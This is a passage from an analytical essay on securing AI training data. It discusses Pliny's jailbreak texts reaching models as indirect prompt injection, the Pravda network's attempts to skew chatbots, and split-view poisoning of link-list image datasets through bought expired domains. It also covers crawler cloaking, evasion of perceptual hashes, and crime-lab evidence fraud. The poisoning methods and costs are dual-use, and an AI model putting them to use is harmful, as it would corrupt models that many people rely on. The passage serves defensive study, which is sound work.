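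In a separate episode, Pliny does claim to have planted text on purpose, which Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max found through its search tool. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classifies this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model picks up hostile instructions from outside material while answering. Simonovich adds that it could easily become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories.

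The evidence on Grok 4 is weaker than its frequent retelling suggests. Lakera calls training data full of jailbreaks from X the "likely cause" and links to a single X post. According to the notes for *Jailbreaking AGI*, Latent Space's podcast interview with Pliny, a divider from Pliny's prompts now appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. If that is right, it suggests the divider was learned in training, but it is more a curiosity than a backdoor.

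With perfect custody records, DeepSeek could settle much of this quickly, because the records would show whether its training data included Pliny's repository. If it did, the repository's address, owner, version and download time would all be recorded correctly, and the only warning sign would be that the account belonged to someone famous for jailbreaks. The records for Grok would list a great many genuine posts on X, and the problem might be visible only in how many there were. Neither set of records would reveal what Pliny intended, though a model learns the same thing from a prank, an archive or an attack.

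### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), concludes that the network is almost certainly meant to shape the answers of language models. The dispute is over whether it has done so, and whether through training or search.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated a Russian disinformation network's false claims in 33% of answers. The headline of Meduza's article, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to training data, but the NewsGuard passage that Meduza quotes is about "retrieved data", which the chatbots look up while answering.

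*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025 its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning or as one side of a disagreement. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except poor sources. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, and for grouping false claims that a chatbot repeated with ones that it flagged as disinformation.

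This is good evidence about search but weak evidence about training. The researchers expected successful manipulation of the models to produce Pravda citations in answers to all kinds of questions. But poison on a narrow subject would show up mainly in answers to questions about that subject, and a model is probably easiest to mislead where it has little else to learn from. The test also came early. DFRLab found only 37 English-language Pravda articles in all of Common Crawl in November 2024, so chatbots tested the next April can't have learned much from that source. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that data voids and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots are both involved, which seems the sensible reading.

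By November 2025 the number of archived articles had risen to about 40,000. The network has a sitemap, a directory of all its pages, which helps crawlers find them. Even if a single monthly crawl of 2 billion pages had included all 40,000 articles, they would have made up only 0.002% of it, but they might be most of the available text on an obscure subject.

Nobody yet knows what models have learned from Pravda articles. DFRLab tests this by giving a model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it can write the rest. The method needs a model without chat training. DFRLab used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published.

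DFRLab therefore tried older propaganda. The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian outlet RT, about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But a text's presence in the archive is clearly not enough for a model to reproduce it. DFRLab got no similar completion from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab nonetheless predicts that Pravda articles will "almost certainly skew" future answers. These tests don't show that, because a model that can recite an article doesn't necessarily repeat its claims when somebody asks an ordinary question. Banerjee, too, found no good evidence that Pravda had changed any model through training.

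A perfect custody record for a Pravda article would contain the right domain, the right time and a matching hash. It would not necessarily lead to the original author, since the network copies its material from elsewhere. This copying also makes it risky to trust a story because many websites carry it, since software that counts websites would count the same story on 150 of them as agreement.

### Poisoning as protest

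In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement to feed future models bad information until they become less useful. One such campaign is called Poison Fountain, according to the website PUPUWEB.

If these activists want to make models worse at everything, the result from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan implies that they would have difficulty, because their campaign would have to grow as fast as the corpora do. Quality filters are also meant to remove text that is simply bad.

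The custody records for this material could be flawless. The person who runs the site owns it and intends to publish this exact text, and the crawler saves the text as the server sends it.

A website can send crawlers something different from what it shows readers. This already happens by accident at Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media. Its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so DFRLab found only pages without their text in the archive. A site could also do this deliberately, showing visitors a normal page while sending the crawler poisoned data. The custody record would correctly describe what the crawler received, but an inspector who opened the page in a browser would see nothing wrong.

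### What a developer can do with a known source

In all of these cases, an attacker can poison text from the open web without anyone altering it after the crawler collects it, so the premise that poison enters during handling is false for such text. But a developer who knows where each document came from can still exclude a source, give it less weight or delay using it.

Exclusion suits Pravda best. Researchers have identified its domains and keep a public dashboard of its output, and DFRLab recommends filtering such material out of the archive before training. Without an address attached to each document, a developer would have to recognize the articles by their content. Exclusion is less effective once other sites have copied a story, particularly if deduplication has kept the copy and dropped the original. It can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Carlini and colleagues cite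 a warning that careless filters can erase the experiences of marginalized groups, and any rule that favors established sites will shut out new ones.

Figueroa and Pliny suggest labeling each piece of data with its source and a level of trust, which would let developers give less weight to data they trust less. If a developer keeps only one in ten documents from the sources it trusts least, an attacker using those sources who needs 250 documents in the corpus must get about 2,500 through the other filters. That might discourage a hobbyist, but a government wouldn't be deterred.

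Weighting sources by trust makes frontrunning worse. A poisoned sentence in a Wikipedia snapshot would be trusted as much as the rest of Wikipedia, and if the developer repeats the sources it trusts most, the model would see the sentence more often.

Delay is more promising, partly because some delay already occurs. If Romano is right that about six months pass between publication and a new model, the developer can use that time to check the data against what outsiders have discovered. A developer who collected Pravda pages in November 2024 could have read NewsGuard's report four months later and removed them before training. But this only works if someone examines the sources. Volunteers watch Wikipedia and a few research groups watch Pravda, but an attacker's new blog could sit in quarantine for a year without anyone reading it.

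## Tamper-evidence: physical seals and cryptographic hashes

A developer who excludes a source or gives it less weight relies on the data staying the same afterwards. The second premise in the argument for custody is that seals expose every later change. Evidence rooms use tape and numbered tags as seals, and the equivalent for data is the cryptographic hash.

### How quickly seals fail

Roger Johnston led teams that tested seals at two US national laboratories, Los Alamos and later Argonne. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), he contrasts seals with locks, which slow an intruder down, and alarms, which summon a guard. A seal only leaves evidence of a break-in for an inspector to find later. Calling a seal "tamper-proof" is therefore a mistake, because a seal that nobody could damage could not record an intrusion. An intruder defeats a seal by opening the container and closing it again without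 the inspector noticing. Cutting the seal off doesn't defeat it, since the inspector will see that it is missing.

In an early study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia tested 94 seal designs, including 28 adhesive tapes, the same broad type as evidence tape. They defeated all 94 with cheap tools that one person could carry. A practiced attacker needed 4.3 minutes on average. The quickest attack took three seconds and the slowest about two hours.

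By 2006 the Los Alamos team had closely studied 244 designs, including 46 that were in use for nuclear safeguards. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, gives these figures for the fastest attack on each:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
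| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals did hardly any better than cheap ones. The most expensive design cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but on average each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal.

These numbers are less certain than they look because they depend on the team's judgment of what counted as fooling an inspector. The team ran rigorous blind tests with real users or inspectors for only 7% of its 393 attacks, and informal tests for another 7%. For about half, users saw a demonstration or heard a briefing and agreed that the attack would work. For the remaining third, the team relied on its own experience. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) repeats the results from Argonne for the same 244 seals, so it is not a second study. It lists the chain of custody of evidence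 among the uses of seals but gives no separate result for it.

In a blind test at a 2006 conference on seals, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection specialists to pick out the food and drug packages that an undergraduate had opened quickly with ordinary tools. The specialists did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is probably an easier target than a signed evidence bag, but the specialists knew that some of the packages were suspect.

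### The people who inspect them

About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly changes in how people install and check the seal. One is to give inspectors a genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking, which they rarely have. Johnston (2005) argues in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* that defeating a seal is mainly a matter of fooling people. A modest seal that someone checks carefully can therefore work better than a sophisticated one that nobody looks at.

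Election workers in New Jersey did little to check the seals on their voting machines. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) describes numbered plastic seals on the cartridges that hold the vote totals. When the polls closed, workers were supposed to cut the seal and write its number on a form. Appel, an expert witness in a lawsuit over the machines, looked at 50 forms from the February 2008 primary and found that half had a seal number, while the rest had a blank or the number of the voting machine. That November, observers watched five precincts close, and in two of them the workers left the seals on the floor. The workers had no list of the correct numbers to check against, and no county clerk refused to certify an election because of a missing number.

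Fifty forms and five precincts are small samples, but the failure is basic. Appel lists eight conditions for an effective seal, including protected records of the seal numbers, regular inspections, trained inspectors and some action when an inspector finds a problem. A seal is likely to fail if any condition is missing, and half of them concern people and records.

Johnston also identifies a design flaw in ordinary seals. They hold the evidence of a break-in until the inspector arrives, so the intruder can repair the damage or fit a counterfeit. The Los Alamos team therefore built prototypes that hold a secret and erase it when somebody opens the container. The inspector checks whether the secret is still there, so repairing the seal doesn't hide the break-in. Hashing avoids the same flaw more simply, because the record can be kept where the intruder has no access.

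### Hashing three files

Suppose a dataset has three files: the password tutorial (x₁), a soup recipe (x₂), and a court judgment (x₃). The hash function, H, is usually SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits, written as 64 letters and digits. Even the smallest change to a file gives an unrelated hash. For instance, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

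The developer computes h₁ = H(x₁), h₂ = H(x₂) and h₃ = H(x₃) when the files arrive, and stores the hashes separately from the files. Just before training, the developer hashes the files again. If someone has added a sentence to the recipe, the second hash no longer matches, while the other two still do. The developer then knows which file changed, but not who changed it or what the original text was. Restoring the recipe requires a spare copy, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

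The median physical seal took 43 seconds to defeat. To defeat the hash, an intruder must find a different, poisoned recipe with the same hash. Each attempt has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of success, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has found a practical shortcut.

Hashes are also easier to inspect than physical seals. The inspector always has a genuine reference, the recorded hash, and the new hash either matches it or doesn't. Spotting a mismatch takes no training, and a computer can reliably make a billion such comparisons.

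### Hash trees and transparency logs

A list of a billion hashes is itself a file that someone could alter. A hash tree reduces the list to a single hash. For the three files, the developer first joins the hashes of the tutorial and the recipe and hashes the result, then does the same with that result and the hash of the judgment:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃)

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. A change to any of the files changes the root, so the developer only has to protect 64 characters, which would fit in a newspaper advertisement.

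The tree also lets someone prove that one file belongs to the dataset without handing over the rest. To prove it for the recipe, a supplier provides the recipe, h₁ and h₃. The customer hashes the recipe to get h₂, combines that with h₁ to get h₁₂, then combines h₁₂ with h₃ and checks that the result matches the published root. With a billion files, the tree has about 30 levels, so the proof needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

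A root alone doesn't show whether the publisher gave everyone the same one or later replaced it. A transparency log, a public list that people can add to but not secretly rewrite, lets people detect a replacement. Suppose the log contains only the tutorial and the recipe on Monday, so its root is h₁₂. On Tuesday the publisher adds the judgment, and the root becomes H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃). Anyone who saved Monday's root can ask for h₃, compute H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃) and compare the result with Tuesday's root. If the publisher swapped the recipe overnight, the two won't match.

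The publisher can still swap the recipe without being detected if nobody saved Monday's root. A dishonest publisher could also keep two logs and show them to different customers, so the customers have to compare roots with each other. Carlini and colleagues suggest a log of this kind for web datasets, modeled on certificate transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that browsers use to recognize websites. It would expose a maintainer who gave different customers different data, whether through malice or a break-in.

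### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that two files are identical. This is useful only to the extent that the original file can be trusted, which depends on who hashed it and when.

A hash cannot reveal tampering by someone who can change both the file and the recorded hash. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on damaging image classifiers through subtle changes to their training images, therefore recommends keeping a master copy that the defenders know is clean and computing the hashes from it. Signed attestations can at least establish who computed a hash.

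The timing of the hash matters just as much. If somebody hashes a file after an attacker has poisoned it, as in frontrunning, the poisoned file will pass the hash check.

The hash function must also be strong. Researchers can produce two files with the same hash under MD5, an older function, but there is still no practical way to match the MD5 hash of a file that somebody else made. *Trainwreck* therefore overstates the known weakness when it warns that an attacker may easily be able to adjust a poisoned file to match a recorded MD5 hash. The weakness still matters on the open web, because an attacker may own the page from the start and so control both the version that the maintainer hashes and the later replacement.

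The log also has to account for the new hash whenever the pipeline changes a file on purpose. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, an inspector can run it again on the original file and check that the result has the new hash. But if the pipeline uses a language model to rewrite the text, a second run may produce different words, and the inspector then has to trust the log.

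### Split-view poisoning

The most thoroughly studied attack that a hash can stop involves image datasets. LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, lists about five billion captioned images. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and many are under copyright, so LAION, the organization that compiled the dataset, distributes only the captions and links to the images. LAION's *Questions, answered* tells people who want their pictures removed that the datasets contain no copies to remove. Anyone training on the images has to download them from the original websites, perhaps years after LAION looked at them.

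Some datasets are distributed as lists of links instead of the content itself. This allows an attack that Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different things at the same link. The attack happens during the period that custody is supposed to cover. The premise that poison enters during handling can therefore hold for these datasets, although it failed for text that was already poisoned when the crawler arrived.

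An attacker can replace a dataset's linked images without breaking into anything, because domain names are leased. When an owner stops paying for a name, anyone can buy it and choose what its links lead to. Unlike frontrunning, this requires no timing, since every download after the purchase will fetch the new image. The attacker can't change the captions, which stay in the maintainer's list.

In 2022 the team looked up every domain in ten datasets, twice from each of two data centers, to see which had expired. The share of images hosted on expired domains was lowest in the English part of LAION-5B, at 0.29%, and highest in a collection of celebrity photographs from 2010, at 6.48%. Older datasets tend to have a larger share of images on expired domains, but new datasets can have them too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images,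 about 750,000, for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting links, and some of the domains had expired before the release.

The cheapest approach is to buy domains that host many images each. At July 2023 prices, domains hosting at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets would have cost less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a smaller LAION dataset, that is about 40,000 images.

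An attacker gains nothing by buying a dataset's expired domains if everybody already has a copy of the dataset. To find out whether people were still downloading, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the incoming requests, answering all of them with a "not found" error. The server received about 15 million requests a month, most of which could have come from ordinary crawlers. The researchers therefore counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the links they controlled, including some from all six domains, and if at least half its requests to those domains were for that dataset. Even by this strict count, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months, all of which an attacker who owned the same domains could have poisoned.

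### A thousand swapped images

Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoned images would work with captions that the attacker can't edit. They chose captions from LAION-400M that suited their purpose and whose images were hosted on domains an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of those images in their own copy of the dataset, then trained an OpenCLIP model, which learns to match images with text, on that copy.

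Attempts to make the model mistake a particular image for something else succeeded 60% of the time. Attempts to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a particular image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. The thousand poisoned images made up 0.00025% of the dataset.

So $60 would buy about 40 times as many images as the test used. This slightly overstates what an attacker could do with $60, because the cheapest domains may not have the right captions. That is presumably why the test's assumed budget was $1,000, but an individual could afford either amount.

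The team also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains whose owners and images had both changed since the dataset's release. For Conceptual Captions 3M, an older Google dataset, they had the original images and could check every domain that hosted more than ten of them. One domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of hashes found two more, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images.

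The researchers found no attack on LAION-400M either, though that search was much weaker. Nobody had saved the original files, so they compared numerical summaries of the images. By April 2022, five months after the dataset's release, 175 million images across 4.1 million domains counted as modified. The researchers examined only a few thousand of those domains, about one in a thousand, including the 700 with the most modified images. An attacker who swapped only 1,000 images would have had a good chance of going unnoticed.

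### What the hash defense costs

The remedy is for the maintainer to publish a hash with each link, and for the download program to hash each file it receives and discard any that don't match. Carlini and colleagues proposed this to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a checking option to *img2dataset*, a free program that can fetch 100 million images in 20 hours on one machine. This program made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

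Earlier practice had been patchy. One version of LAION-5B included hashes, but they covered the text of the link and the caption, which stays the same when somebody swaps the image. Two older face datasets did have proper image hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them, and one of those two scripts did so only if the user ran a separate program. As with the blank forms in New Jersey, the safeguard existed but was mostly not used. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the researchers had first published their warning, had no image hashes.

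Hashes added late may also be computed from files that have already been altered. Nobody kept LAION-400M's original files, so its hashes were presumably computed from a later download. If an attacker had swapped an image before that download, the hash would match the attacker's version.

Where the hashes are good, they are expensive in lost data. Conceptual Captions 3M had 3.3 million images in 2018. When the team downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as before. The other 1.8 million had changed, usually, one assumes, because a website had resized or recompressed its pictures. A user who enforced the hashes would throw away 62% of the images that still existed and keep a third of the original dataset:

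1.1 / 3.3 ≈ 33%

If the loss was steady over the five years, about 20% of the remaining matches disappeared each year. Someone who downloads a dataset soon after its release would therefore lose far fewer matches than someone who downloads it five years later, when about two thirds would be gone.

The user also cannot investigate the mismatches. If an attacker had swapped 1,000 of the images, the swapped images would be hidden among 1.8 million false alarms. An evidence custodian can ask the collector to explain a mismatch, but the user has nobody to ask and must either discard every image that fails or accept them all.

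The maintainer can avoid the problem by storing the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that does this, partly because other people can change what a link leads to and partly to spare the original hosts, often public institutions, the cost of repeated downloads. Its images are in the public domain. A maintainer who stored the copyrighted images in LAION-5B would probably face legal claims.

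### Looser fingerprints

A perceptual hash tolerates harmless changes. It summarizes what an image looks like, so a photograph and a slightly smaller copy get the same or nearly the same fingerprint. Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, would keep many of the 1.8 million changed images from being rejected.

Perceptual hashes would also make the attack possible again. A failed attempt to match a SHA-256 hash doesn't show an attacker how to get closer. But a perceptual hash changes gradually as the image changes, so software can adjust an image little by little until it has the hash the attacker wants. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes this for systems that scan phones for illegal pictures. Its method produces images that look like one thing to a person but have the hash of something else, and it works especially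 well against perceptual hashes that are themselves neural networks. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning.

Some attackers wouldn't have to go to that trouble. The changes in *Trainwreck* are hard to see when a person looks at one image at a time, and perceptual hashes are designed to ignore small changes.

Fingerprints for whole datasets involve the same trade-off. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) presents a tool from a security company that fingerprints a dataset with a technique called MinHash. MinHash runs every item through many hash functions and keeps only the lowest value from each, so datasets that share most of their items also share most of these values. This is handy for noticing that a supplier's data closely resembles a dataset already known to be bad. But suppose an attacker replaces 250 documents out of a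 billion, and the fingerprint consists of 1,000 values. The chance that even one value changes is about

1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.05%

because 250 documents have left the dataset and 250 have joined it. A similarity fingerprint would miss the gibberish attack 1,999 times out of 2,000, while the root of a hash tree would change every time.

### Link lists in 2026

Researchers still share datasets as lists of links. LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, after Stanford researchers found that the original contained links to images of child abuse. In May 2026, the hosting site Hugging Face showed 1,781 downloads in the previous month for one English-language portion of the new list. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the list gives a hash of each image file with its link. That would be an improvement if the hash is of the image itself, rather than of the link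 and caption as in the earlier version.

Video datasets are also starting to rely on links. In September 2026, LAION's *Open by default*, an overview of the organization's projects, listed a dataset built on 1.3 billion video links. These lead to particular video platforms whose domains are unlikely to lapse, so the main risk may be missing videos rather than swapped ones.

*Theia* (2026) shows that a careful download can still lack any defense against swapped images. Its software rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a dataset published as a list of links, and had to collect exactly 100,000 intact images despite dead links. The program checks that each file is complete and isn't an error page saved under an image's name. An attacker's replacement would pass because it is also a complete image.

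None of this affects a company that crawls the web itself and trains on the files it saved, because there is no second download to attack. The company can still use hashes to detect tampering with its stored files by intruders or employees. For anyone who starts from a list of links, protection depends largely on the download program's settings. By default, img2dataset stores a SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads, but it compares that hash with the maintainer's only if the user asks it to. Without that comparison, the stored hashes only record what the servers sent, even if an image has changed since the maintainer hashed it.

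## Custody records when the custodian fails

A hash offers little protection against a custodian who can change both the data and the recorded hash. Relying on custody records therefore means assuming that custodians are honest or that somebody checks them. The cases of Annie Dookhan, Sonja Farak and Yvonne "Missy" Woods, who all tested evidence for American crime laboratories, show that this assumption can be false for a long time before anybody acts.

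### Annie Dookhan and the computer glitch

Dookhan joined the Hinton drug laboratory in Boston as a chemist in November 2003, according to a 2013 Massachusetts court opinion by Justice Spina. She later admitted tampering with evidence and testing only a fraction of the samples she claimed to have tested, as the Associated Press' *Report Finds Multiple Problems in Massachusetts Drug Lab* (2014) recounts. Reporting a result without running the test is called dry labbing. A custody record can't expose it, because the sample still travels from the safe to the chemist and back.

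Dookhan's output was a better clue. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) puts her output at 8,391 samples in 2004 and 8,777 in 2005, when the next most productive chemist averaged 3,640 a year. After the *Melendez-Diaz* ruling in June 2009, chemists had to spend much more time testifying in court, and everyone's output fell. Dookhan's soon recovered to nearly twice that of the next chemist, although she was regularly in court too.

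To track custody, the laboratory's evidence officers and chemists initialed a paper logbook, and the officers also scanned each sample's barcode into a database. The database rejected a scan into the safe if it already listed the sample as there. So if a chemist took a sample without signing it out, the officer could not scan it back in. The chemist's name was also missing when the officer entered the test results.

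These were two good warning signs, but the staff explained both away. Officers reported the missing names to their supervisor several times. Each time, the supervisor said it must be a computer glitch, and the officers typed the names in by hand. When a returned sample would not scan, officers sometimes put it in the safe, assuming a colleague had already scanned it.

On June 16, 2011, the evidence office discovered that Dookhan had taken 90 samples without any record. She had taken another 30 the same way in May. The state did not close the laboratory until August 30, 2012, and a court convicted her in 2013.

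The inspector general's staff later went through the custody records for 2006 to 2012 and found four kinds of gap:

| What was missing | Samples |
|---|---|
| Chemist's initials in the logbook | 769 |
| Evidence officer's initials in the logbook | 294 |
| Both sets of initials in the logbook | 81 |
| Any record, on paper or in the database, that the sample left the safe | 196 |

Many of the missing initials look like slips, such as skipping the last line of a long list, but most of the 196 samples with no record at all trace to Dookhan. She removed 120 of them on two occasions in 2011 and tested at least 39 of the other 76, for a total of at least 159, or 81%. Anyone who had counted them would have known whom to investigate first, but the laboratory had no policy of reviewing its custody records. It didn't inventory its safe either. When state police did so in 2012, 157 samples that the database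 listed as present were not there, though police departments confirmed that they had most of them.

The missing signatures were not themselves the fraud. According to the office's announcement, *Inspector General Cunha Releases Hinton Drug Lab Report Finding Dookhan Acted Alone* (2014), investigators found no evidence that Dookhan had altered the database or other chemists' samples. If she had signed for those 90 samples, her custody record for them would have been flawless, and she might have kept her job longer.

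Chemistry World's *Convicted chemist was 'sole bad actor' at US drug lab* put the number of drug cases that might need revisiting at 40,000. It is harder to establish how many of those results were wrong. In a court filing, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2016) pointed out that the inspector general had concentrated on cases in which Dookhan added drugs to samples, and not on dry labbing, which means reporting a result without running the test. A second test can expose an altered sample, but not a dry-labbed result that happens to be correct. A chemist who writes "cocaine" without testing will often be right, because police usually have some reason to think that the powder is cocaine.

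The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General later retested samples for which the laboratory had obtained inconsistent results but not disclosed them, and did not find widespread inaccuracies. This is reassuring about the laboratory's chemistry, but much less informative about certificates for tests that nobody ran.

### Sonja Farak and the edited weights

Dookhan left gaps in the record, whereas Farak, a chemist at the state's smaller drug laboratory in Amherst, made the record agree with what she had done. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Investigative Report Pursuant to Commonwealth v. Cotto, 471 Mass. 97 (2015)* (2016) summarizes her grand jury testimony, the source of most of what is known about how she did it.

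Farak was addicted to drugs. In late 2004 or early 2005 she began consuming the laboratory's reference standards, the known substances that chemists use for comparison. By 2009 she had nearly finished the methamphetamine, and she started on the samples police had sent in. At first she took only about 5%, which could pass for normal loss from testing and evaporation. Later she took more and sometimes made up the difference with baking soda, soap or candle wax.

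When Farak had stolen from a sample that was likely to go to a colleague, she changed its recorded weight in the evidence computer to match what was left. The colleague weighed the bag, found that it agreed with the record and didn't notice the theft. Farak then changed the entry back to the original weight.

Farak also weakened the seals. Springfield's police delivered their samples in open bags, and the laboratory closed them with its own heat sealer. She turned the sealer's temperature down so that she could pull a bag open without damaging it, then sealed it again over the original mark. For samples assigned to her supervisor, she also needed his initials. About half a dozen times, she used empty bags that he had already initialed and left on his desk. She practiced forging a second colleague's initials but decided that the result was not convincing.

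In October 2012, state police inspected the laboratory and interviewed Farak for 15 to 20 minutes. She testified that she had smoked crack that morning and again at lunch, and that the officers voiced no suspicions.

An ordinary comparison of the paperwork with the bags exposed Farak. On January 17, 2013, an evidence officer was matching certificates to samples before returning a batch to Springfield and found that two samples were missing. The next day, the officer and the supervisor found the missing samples' packaging cut open at Farak's workstation. Farak had reported both samples as cocaine, but the supervisor retested the contents and found that neither was. Police arrested her the following day, about eight years after she began.

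Nobody can determine the number of affected cases from the records, because Farak had edited them. She insisted that her test results were accurate and that she had stolen from her colleagues' samples only after those colleagues had tested them. In 2015 the state's highest court ordered a procedure for defendants to find out whether her misconduct had affected their cases.

Her supervisor, the person best placed to check her, was also opening evidence. He had no money to buy reference standards, so he made them from small amounts of the police samples, and two of the chemists knew. Theft is easier in a laboratory where everyone is used to bags being slightly underweight.

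### Missy Woods and the missing data

Woods was a DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, and CBS News describes her as the bureau's top DNA scientist. Associated Press' *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* reports that prosecutors accused her of manipulating and omitting test data to get through the testing faster. The First Judicial District Attorney's Office's *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty* (2026) dates the conduct from 2008 to 2023. The bureau said it learned of the problem in September 2023. According to Vaccarelli's *Colorado Bureau of Investigation director says department missed signs* (2026), the bureau's director has since acknowledged that it overlooked warning signs for years.

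Prosecutors charged Woods with 102 felonies in January 2025. In June 2026 she pleaded guilty to four: cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 criminal cases are in doubt, while the Associated Press refers to hundreds. The judge who sentenced Woods on September 8, 2026, said, "At its core, this case is about trust," according to Colorado Politics' *Disgraced ex CBI analyst Missy Woods sentenced to prison in DNA scandal* (2026). She received ten years in prison, with shorter concurrent terms on the other counts.

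The damage also affected cases that prosecutors might otherwise have won. In one murder case, the defendant faced a possible life sentence, but prosecutors accepted a plea deal with a maximum of 32 years, apparently because they were worried about the bureau's DNA work.

Of the three, Woods comes closest to a custodian of training data, which exists only as files. A swab can sit in a sealed bag with every signature in place while somebody deletes half of its test results. Custody of an object doesn't cover the file about it unless somebody keeps a separate record for the file.

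The custodians in these three scandals lasted about seven and a half years, eight years and fifteen years, though three cases can't show how common such custodians are. AI developers replace their models far more often than every seven years, so one bad custodian could handle data for several generations of models. Two of the three employees also stood out at work, Dookhan for her speed and Woods for her standing, so a developer that relaxes checks on its most productive people may be relaxing them for the wrong people.

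### Signed attestations in place of initials

A data pipeline can replace initials in a logbook with attestations, which are digitally signed statements that somebody carried out a certain step on certain inputs. The signer produces the signature with a private key, a secret number without which nobody can produce it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Take the dataset of three files, a password tutorial, a soup recipe and a court judgment, and let R₀ be the root of its hash tree when the files arrive. First, a filter drops the recipe, and the remaining two files have the root R₁. Then a second program deletes the programmer's email address from the tutorial, and the result has the root R₂. Each step produces one attestation:

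A₁ = Sign(k₁; R₀, P₁, R₁)

A₂ = Sign(k₂; R₁, P₂, R₂)

Here P₁ and P₂ are hashes of the two programs with their settings, and k₁ and k₂ are the private keys of whoever ran them. Before training, a checking program verifies both signatures. It confirms that R₀ is the root recorded at collection, that the first step's output is the second step's input, and that the data about to go into the model has the root R₂. (Showing that the model really trained on that data is a separate problem.)

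Suppose an intruder wants to add a poisoned product review. If the intruder adds it to storage between the two steps, the second program starts from files whose root is not R₁, and the chain breaks. But if the intruder controls the machine that runs the filter, the intruder can add the review before that machine computes R₁. Both attestations then pass every check. The first is correct that files with the root R₁ came out of the filtering machine, but it doesn't establish whether the filter put them there.

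Several tools implement parts of this scheme. In-toto is an open standard for writing such statements. It also lets a project's owner sign a plan listing which steps must happen and whose keys may sign each one. The check fails if there is an unplanned step or a valid signature from the wrong person. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a system protects its statements from forgery.

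Sigstore is a free signing service that lets people sign files without having to guard a private key for years. A person or program logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, signs, and records the signature in a transparency log. Sigstore's model-signing tool covers all the files of a finished model with one signature. A customer can then check whether anyone swapped a file after the developer signed it, but the signature gives no information about the training data.

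An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, earlier models and software that went into a model, with their versions. It is most useful after somebody discovers a poisoned source, because a developer can look up which models used it. But the supplier writes the list and can leave out a source, either unknowingly or on purpose. Signing the list shows who made it but doesn't ensure that it is complete.

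### Genuine signatures on malicious packages

Two attacks in 2026 showed what happens to attestations when an attacker gets inside the system that signs them. Both were attacks on software, not training data. The malware, built to steal passwords and keys, spread through npm, a public registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages.

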